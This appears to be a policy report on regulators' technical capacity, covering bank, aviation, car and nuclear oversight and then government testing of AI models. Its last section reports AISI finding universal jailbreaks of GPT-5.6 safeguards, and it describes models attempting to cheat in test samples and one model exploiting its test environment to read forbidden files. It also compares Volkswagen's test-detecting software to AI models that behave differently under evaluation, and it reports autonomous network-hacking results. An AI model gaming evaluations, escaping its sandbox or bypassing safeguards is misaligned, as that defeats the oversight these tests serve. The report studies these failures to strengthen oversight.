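### Two supervisors for the same bank

Neither experiment compares a well-resourced public body with a poorly resourced one. American bank supervision comes closer to that comparison. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor, and the two take turns examining many of these banks. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* explains that examinations take place every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition. Examiners rate the bank's overall soundness from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), a score called the CAMELS rating.

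Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the scheduled rotation between federal and state supervisors to compare their ratings of the same bank, for banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule determines who supervises a bank, supervisors cannot pick the weaker banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then reversed some of the downgrades. Banks also reported worse loans when the federal supervisor was in charge, so the supervisor's strictness affected the banks' own figures. Banks that state supervisors treated more leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

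In an earlier working paper, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain part of the difference. By April 2013 they attributed it to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a job in banking.

The rotation gives good evidence that the supervisors differ but much weaker evidence about why, because it changes which supervisor examines a bank in a given year without varying a supervisor's budget, expertise or loyalties one at a time. A state agency that is short of examiners and also worries about local jobs will be lenient for two reasons, and the ratings alone are not enough to separate them. *Supervising Failing Banks*, a set of research slides from 2026, uses the same rotation more narrowly,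 to find banks that happened to face strict supervision early in the 2008 financial crisis. This doesn't require knowing what made their supervisors strict.

### When the firm supplies the measurement

The bank examiners formed their own opinion of each bank, but the international rules known as Basel II let large banks use their own risk models to help decide how much capital they needed. Germany introduced these rules in 2007. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Banks generally want to hold less of it, and the rules required less for loans that a bank's model rated as safer.

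Before supervisors approved one of these models, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. Supervisors withheld approval when they were dissatisfied, and banks had to validate approved models every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors lacked the resources to examine them all at once.

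*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the resulting delays to compare banks' risk estimates. A company might borrow from two large banks, each of which estimates the probability that the company will default within a year. The first bank's supervisor has approved its model, so a lower estimate reduces its capital requirement. The second bank is still waiting for approval to use its model for the loan, so a lower estimate has no such effect. Because both banks are estimating the same probability, their estimates should agree on average.

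Banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected required capital. For a loan to a typical company, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet losses and interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were riskier than their models implied. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the approved models by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

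The gap was widest where banks had the most to gain from underestimating risk, including when they were short of capital. It was also wider under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. The data set covered 1,603 German banks, but the comparison of risk estimates relies on only the 45 that had chosen to use their own models.

Behn and colleagues found that the underestimation of risk grew as banks made new loans. Estimates for existing borrowers did not suddenly fall when a supervisor approved a model. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, since a bank could have produced this pattern without altering any numbers, by lending more to companies whose risk its model happened to underrate.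 They compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

Banks had to start the approval process with models that performed well and had plenty of data, which makes the poor estimates from approved models more striking than if the order had been random. The comparison also controls for differences between banks in each year. It cannot show whether more expert supervisors would have caught the problem, because all the German banks faced essentially the same supervisory system.

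### Future employers and deadlines

Staff of a public body can have personal reasons to be lenient. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether inventions deserve patents, and some later take jobs with firms whose applications they handled. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

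The examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them but did not, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Examiners might approve a firm's applications and want to join it simply because they admire its work, but that would not easily explain these patterns. The patents that resulted from this leniency received fewer citations, a common if rough measure of a patent's quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann call the evidence suggestive of capture. It supports Laffont and Tirole's concern about future jobs, although Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of the same motive among state bank supervisors.

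Skilled reviewers can also run out of time. In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect fees from drug companies, and the agency accepted deadlines for reviewing new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the agency's most serious kind.

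Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also challenged some of the data. For both reasons, the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, even if nobody rushes. Still, the study suggests that a shortage of time can weaken even a highly expert agency like the FDA, which can refuse to let a drug onto the market.

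### From pollution and loans to AI models

The six studies vary different things, and only some of them bear on skill.

| Study | What differed | What it mainly isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, audits | Who assigned, paid and checked the auditor | Pay and selection |
| Duflo and colleagues, inspections | Number of visits, with the extra ones random | Quantity of inspection, apart from knowledge of where to look |
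| Agarwal and colleagues | State or federal supervisor | Institutional differences, with resources and local loyalties mixed together |
| Behn and colleagues | Whether a bank's estimate affected its capital | The firm's incentive when it supplies the measurement |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Whether the applicant was a possible employer | Career incentives |
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | Closeness to a deadline | Time pressure |

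None of these studies varies inspectors' skill while holding everything else constant, as an experiment would if it sent trained and untrained inspectors to the same plants for the same pay. The studies are good evidence that technical capacity is not sufficient, since qualified auditors in Gujarat reported only about a third of violations. They provide much less evidence on how much skill a public body needs.

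The Gujarat reform is difficult to apply to AI because test results are harder to compare. Indian law specifies the pollutant and the limit, and two competent teams sampling the same outlet should get similar readings, so a large gap is good evidence that someone has misreported. Two honest teams testing an AI model can get very different scores because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. They may also disagree about whether a task represents a real danger. A gap between their scores is therefore not enough to tell whether the first team was lenient, less skilled or testing something else.

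AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect. A factory's waste water changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test months later. If both teams also agree on the tools, the number of attempts and the grading, a repeat check could show whether the first team ran the test properly, though not whether it was the right test to run.

Researchers could catch the German banks' errors because many companies borrow money and some default every year. There is no similar tally of AI-assisted chemical attacks, so a developer's estimate of that risk could be far too low for years without anyone knowing. A developer would still have the same incentive as the banks if its own test results decided how expensive its safeguards had to be. Regulators could look for the same pattern in more frequent events, for example by comparing how often a developer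 predicts users will get past a filter with how often they do.

Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, whereas the Gujarat inspection study found discretion valuable. The findings are compatible because the German banks used their discretion to lower their own requirements, while the Gujarat board, a regulator, used it to find heavy polluters. By analogy, public testers should be free to decide where to probe a model, but developers should have less freedom in scoring the tests that determine their obligations.

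Public testing bodies are not funded by fees from the developers they test, so the conflict of interest in Gujarat applies most directly to private evaluators that developers hire. But a public body that relies on voluntary access faces a milder version of it. Random assignment would reduce the conflict if there were several qualified testers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as testers of frontier AI probably do. Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to rank and hundreds of plants on which to compare them.

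The clean-up by Gujarat's dirtiest plants is less likely to be repeated by AI developers in Britain and the United States, because the testing bodies there have nothing comparable to the power of Gujarat's pollution board to cut off a plant's electricity.

The findings on careers and deadlines probably carry over best to AI testing, because they depend less on what the inspector is measuring. Disagreement about the right measurement may strengthen these pressures. A tester who has an ambiguous result, faces a release date in a few days and hopes to work for the developer can find several defensible reasons to give the model the benefit of the doubt.

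## Case histories from aviation, cars and nuclear power

Official inquiries and histories can cover a regulator's work over a much longer period than an experiment can, and the best of them record who knew what and when. Four cases are especially useful for judging public technical capacity: Boeing's 737 MAX, Volkswagen's diesel cars, Toyota's electronic throttles, and American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident.

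### What the aviation regulator did not learn

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

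The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design in 2017. For more than 50 years it had delegated some of this work to qualified people in industry. It used to appoint them individually, and each dealt directly with an FAA contact. A programme created in 2005 authorised whole companies instead, to free the FAA's staff from routine work and let them concentrate on new and safety-critical designs. Boeing came to appoint and manage about 1,500 of its own employees as the FAA's representatives, with Boeing managers between them and the FAA's engineers.

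An international panel of regulators examined the result in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the panel's staffing figures. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff, some of them new to the work. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing (32%), and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

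The committee's investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and found several occasions when Boeing knew something important about MCAS that the FAA did not.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of this told the FAA |
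| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed | No evidence that the representative passed this on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail's stabilizer at low speed | Hours later, officials who did not know about the redesign agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
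| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The representative did not tell the FAA |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, so the simulator result was clearly relevant. But Boeing had no duty to report the result, and the committee accepts that not all of these failures to disclose information broke FAA rules.

The FAA kept the review of MCAS for itself until late in the process, when it handed final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents describing the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). FAA engineers reviewed the software in detail only after the first crash, when some of them saw a full account of how it worked for the first time.

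The FAA therefore had ample legal power, since it could refuse to certify the plane, and it had some able engineers. But it lacked information that it could have demanded if it had known to ask. More engineers with time to follow the design might have asked for it. An audit published in 2015 had already found that the FAA had no good way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee delegated work, and that its checks often turned up minor paperwork errors.

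The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed "regulatory capture". Their best evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing over the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The agency did not lack expertise in those disputes. In a survey of the FAA's certification service, 56% of staff thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety. Among Boeing's representatives who answered a 2016 company survey, 39% reported "undue pressure". Managers can have sound reasons for overruling an engineer, so two disputes and a survey of FAA staff opinion fall somewhat short of the demanding definition of capture that Carpenter and Moss propose.

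A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, was more restrained. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS. It also found that the delegation programme did not give Boeing's representatives enough independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

### The argument that delegation was not to blame

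After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) came close to clearing the delegation system of blame. The FAA had kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, through several years of design review rather than delegating it, and had tested MCAS on its own certification flights. Its inspectors shared Boeing's crucial assumption that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency with a standard checklist. The rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human one.

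If that is right, the FAA could well have approved the same plane even if its own employees had done every task under the same rules and with the same assumption. An earlier investigation of Boeing's 787 supports this. After batteries on the plane caught fire in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing. Delegation had also coincided with an excellent safety record, with one passenger death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018. Air Freight News' *Senators Sam Graves & Garret Graves comment on expert review* (2020) reports that Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said the review "clearly dispels the narrative" of a broken system.

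The weak point in this argument is that the FAA had an outdated description of the system, so keeping control of the decision was of little use. The Special Committee called its work collaborative and not an investigation, and KVIA reported that the committee had not examined Boeing's emails, from which much of the later evidence came. The international panel, whose members work in this field, thought with hindsight that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls.

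Missing information thus explains the crashes better than delegation by itself does. Boeing's form of delegation made it easier for information to go missing, because the people who knew about the problem were Boeing employees who communicated with the FAA through Boeing's managers.

### Reform, and the return of Boeing's authority

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate work on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. These provisions correspond closely to the failures over MCAS and mainly address the FAA's access to information and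 its independence from manufacturers, though the law also gave the agency money to hire specialists.

Changing the law did not remove the pressure on the FAA's judgement. A separate investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, begun by its Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for adding new technology to old aircraft designs, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to the 737.

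Each finished plane also needs a certificate that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA took over this job from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Direct inspection did not prevent an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not secured it properly after a repair. The FAA was issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft itself when that plane left the factory. According to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026), accident investigators criticised the FAA's oversight of an earlier step in production, how Boeing removed and refitted parts.

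From 29 September 2025 Boeing and the FAA took turns, week by week, issuing airworthiness certificates for some planes, a little as state and federal supervisors take turns examining banks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings in both kinds of week and let Boeing issue all of these certificates from 20 July 2026. This comparison is better evidence than regulators usually have when they delegate. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and eight months is a short time to detect rare, serious faults. The comparison would also miss any defect that both sets of inspectors overlooked.

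The FAA has kept more of the work on new designs for itself. It certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, on 3 August 2026, after performing or directly reviewing significant work on its flight controls and safety assessments, according to the FAA (2026). In November the inspector general opened another audit, this time of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers.

### Volkswagen and the test that a car could recognise

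The FAA's engineers could not discover Boeing's redesign of MCAS by buying a plane and flying it. Regulators could get access to Volkswagen's cars more easily, because anyone could rent them.

A manufacturer needs approval from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car model, and California's Air Resources Board runs its own approval system. Both agencies relied on a laboratory test in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road.

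The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The engineers put portable analysers in two Volkswagens and a BMW. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment or the demands of real roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results. Both Volkswagens passed when the team tested them on rollers in the Air Resources Board's laboratory.

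The university team had a small grant and no legal power, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. The two agencies took another 16 months to confirm its findings. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and offered to recall and fix the cars. The Air Resources Board then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the problem remained. It could reject Volkswagen's successive explanations because it had its own laboratory, equipment and engineers.

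The agencies had the technical skill to show that Volkswagen's excuses were implausible, but their tests did not, on their own, establish why the cars behaved this way. The company admitted to the software in September 2015 because the agencies could keep its cars off the market and had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

European authorities had similar evidence earlier and did less with it. Scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had measured large gaps between laboratory and road emissions by 2011. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and national governments had known of such gaps for years, yet none had searched for cheating software before the American case became public. They had mostly blamed the gaps on an unrealistic laboratory test. National authorities approved the cars,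 and the Commission's scientists could not make those authorities investigate.

The Volkswagen case is the closest of the four to an AI model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, because repeating the official test more carefully would never have exposed the cheating. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, whereas a model might learn such behaviour in training without its developer's knowledge. Either way, testers need to be free to vary the conditions, as the university team did by testing the cars on the road.

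### Toyota and the engineers from NASA

Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 after reports of sudden acceleration. The recalls concerned floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick, but many people suspected the electronic throttle controls. The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), could not easily investigate that suspicion with its own staff. At a hearing in February 2010, Representative Henry Waxman said NHTSA officials had told his staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers.

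NHTSA asked NASA for help the next month. NASA's engineers studied the throttle's circuits, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. In their February 2011 report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, they said they had found no electronic fault that could cause the large throttle openings drivers described, but warned that this did not prove such a fault could not occur.

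That caution proved sensible. In a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash, Michael Barr, a software expert hired by the plaintiffs, testified that certain faults in the code could open the throttle. He had studied the code for much longer than NASA had. He also said that NASA had been working from wrong information about whether the computer's memory could correct its own errors. The jury found against Toyota, which settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Barr described how a failure could happen but did not show that one had happened in a particular car. But if he was right about the memory, NASA's experts had relied on Toyota for a basic fact even though they had the code.

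In *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), the National Research Council judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation. But it was troubled that the agency could not convincingly answer public doubts about electronics on its own, and it recommended a standing panel of outside experts. The arrangement with NASA resembles hiring contractors to test AI models, except that NASA was another public agency and did not depend on car makers for business.

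In 2014 Toyota admitted misleading the public about its floor mats and pedals, and agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case. Software expertise would not have uncovered that deception. NHTSA needed prompt, honest reports from Toyota and a penalty large enough to deter concealment.

### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

American nuclear power is the favourite example of people who think an industry can oversee itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the electricity companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close them all.

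Every year or two, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, who can recognise bad practice that a written rule might not cover. INPO grades the plant. In the years Rees describes, INPO's president announced the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a poorly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums. The inspectors were highly skilled and had excellent access, and the companies were more willing to be frank because INPO kept its reports confidential.

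INPO could not close a plant, but the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could, and it kept its own inspectors at every site. According to Rees, self-regulation worked partly because of this power in the background. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's managers, and its top executives soon left.

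The industry did become safer by several measures. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and one or two by the early 1990s. How much INPO contributed is uncertain. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and owners had reason to improve even without peer inspections because frequent shutdowns lost them money.

Confidentiality also kept people living near a plant from learning its grade. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's reports from a public interest group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. The arrangement gave the regulator frank information but excluded the kind of third party that Ayres and Braithwaite would include.

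The most serious doubt comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in time. NRC staff had wanted the plant to inspect for a related problem by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that they had done so largely to limit the owner's costs, a finding the NRC's chairman disputed. The owner later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information. The NRC had skilled staff and the power to shut the plant, but at the least it gave the company the benefit of the doubt when it should not have.

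INPO may also be an unusual success. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied a voluntary safety and environmental programme that the chemical industry set up after its own disasters. It found no sign that members improved faster than other firms, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. At the time, the programme had no equivalent of INPO's inspections. Nuclear companies also mostly sold electricity in separate territories when INPO was founded, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. AI developers compete directly for customers and staff, so they have much more to lose from letting one another's engineers in.

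### How far four cases can go

Case histories are good for establishing how something happened. Boeing's records show who had information about MCAS but did not pass it on, and when, and the dispute with Volkswagen shows which of the company's excuses each new test ruled out. A statistical comparison of many regulators would rarely include that kind of detail.

Case histories are much worse at showing how often a mechanism causes harm than at showing how it can. In 2018, four American aircraft manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft under authority delegated by the FAA, according to agency data cited by the House Transportation Committee. An inquiry into a crash of any of their planes would have found heavy delegation, whether or not it contributed to the crash. The international panel noted that Boeing's representatives could accept whole certification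 plans, which did not seem to be common practice elsewhere. But the House committee examined only Boeing's programme, so it could not compare Boeing with manufacturers that had similar authority and no disaster.

Investigators also know the outcome when they review earlier decisions. A representative's question about a single sensor now looks like an unmistakable warning, but in 2015 it was one of a great many engineering questions. Successes, like failures, attract attention because of their outcomes. Scholars study INPO because it seems to have worked, while dozens of forgettable industry schemes go unstudied.

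Davis-Besse alone is enough to show that technical skill and legal power together do not guarantee good oversight. Toyota's case suggests that an agency can sometimes manage without its own relevant specialists if it can call on another public body that has them. No regulator in the four cases did well without any skilled help, but four cases are too few to conclude that this never happens.

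## What joint tests of AI models have found

Joint tests of AI models provide more direct evidence about the need for public capacity than anything from aviation or nuclear power. But the record covers only about three years, and developers wrote much of it. So far, public testers have mostly confirmed developers' own estimates of what their models can do. Their attacks on the safeguards meant to prevent misuse have produced more new findings.

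### Breaking the safeguards of GPT-5.6

The best-documented case is GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported ways around the safeguards and OpenAI then tried to block them. In every round, AISI found "universal jailbreaks" for hacking, methods that defeat the safeguards across many forbidden requests. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model worse at hacking.

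OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours, the equivalent of one chip running for 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for over a month. With the best jailbreak from OpenAI's search, the model at first completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, but it completed none after repairs. AISI's jailbreaks had therefore been either missed or not yet fixed.

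AISI had advantages that a real attacker would lack. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, and it could see immediately how the filters classified each attempt. An outsider would presumably need longer than a few hours. But the private organisations could also see the screening model's reasoning and the filters' decisions, so access probably doesn't fully explain AISI's success.

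Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, but OpenAI was free to release the model and did so. The testing may also have helped later models. OpenAI checked its next model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. In OpenAI's own tests of resistance to hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, and it is unknown how much AISI's work contributed.

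### Agreement about what models can do

AISI also measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol could hack and compared it with the previous model. OpenAI's card gives the results:

| AISI's test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks solved | 85% | 95% |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, completed | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 |
| "Doing Life", a 23-step attack, reached step 21 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
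| Test samples in which the model tried to cheat | 15% | 12% |

AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "High", the second-highest level in its risk framework, based on its own tests, and AISI's results were consistent with that rating.

With only ten attempts per model, a gap as wide as seven completions against two would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5 three completions instead of two, which would raise that probability to 18%. The other results also favor GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is probably better at hacking, but a public body with only this test could not be confident of that.

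Results also depend on which version of a model the testers receive. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026, and the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI later received a newer version, which completed it in six of ten attempts and also completed a test on a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed. The computing budget also affects results. Performance was still improving when the April tests reached their limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected a larger budget to raise it further.

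### The missing American results

The American centre made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the agreements are meant to promote information sharing and voluntary product improvements, and to help the government understand where the United States stands in international competition. The announcement does not mention any duty to act on findings or any commitment to publish them. On the same day, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

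Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the three American agreements from its website in May without explanation. It also reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found.

OpenAI's card supports this. It has four sections on AISI's work, covering hacking, sabotage, monitoring and safeguards, but its table of contents lists none on the American centre's work. Anthropic's card covers Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with fewer safeguards on Mythos 5 than on Fable 5. For that card, Transformer's account is the only source for the claim.

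A lack of skill is the least convincing explanation. Transformer itself credits the centre with some of the best technical staff in Washington. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has a section on the American centre's hacking tests, directly before the one on AISI's. The centre is unlikely to have lost its ability to test models in the three months between the two cards.

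Transformer reports that during those months the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. It is unclear whether this also restricted what developers could publish about the centre's work. Some findings may be classified, since the agreements provide for testing in classified settings. The two institutes may also have been testing for different things. The centre often tests models whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed. This is the right way to measure a dangerous ability, but it leaves few safeguards for testers to break.

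A count of findings credited to named testers can miss others. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and did not name the partner in its summary.

The US government also influenced the release of GPT-5.6, though it published no finding about the models. OpenAI first offered them only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Transformer describes the testing centre as only peripherally involved in that decision, so the request is not good evidence of what the centre's testers had found.

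System cards are therefore fairly good evidence that the public learnt more from AISI than from the American centre, but much weaker evidence that AISI found more. In terms of the earlier calculation, they reflect only d after any suppression.

### Zero Energy

By the middle of 2026, AISI was running out of difficult hacking tests. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended network with a route through it planted by the designers. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network representing a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no route through this network, so a model had to find one.

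AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped review the design (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). OpenAI supplied its models without their usual safeguards against hacking, including GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Each model began on a machine connected to the network, with no login details and no guidance beyond its objective, which was to take control of the research division's computers.

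| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence but do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would also get twelve in a row about one time in twenty. AISI was also struck that both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulated networks.

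At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs would total about $2,000. The five months of skilled work that preceded them cost more. A government with plenty of computing power but nobody able to design such a network could not have run this test. AISI had meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. A testing body therefore has to keep building new tests, and has to start before a developer hands over a model.

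Even AISI lacked some of the skills it needed. Its partner, SpecterOps, announced on 5 November 2026 that it had joined OpenAI's partner network to offer customers security services that use OpenAI's hacking models (SpecterOps, 2026). There is no sign that this affected the result, but a company that sells services based on a developer's models benefits when those models look impressive. A public body that needs rare skills may struggle to find a contractor without such ties.

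AISI's technical report lists several weaknesses in the test. A mistake in setting up the network gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker would have after gaining a foothold inside. AISI plans to test the intended and actual starting positions separately in the next version. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

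The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. As Thesis9 points out, people spent five months building the network, so comparing the two times is meaningless, though some press coverage suggested that the model had done five months of human work in five hours.

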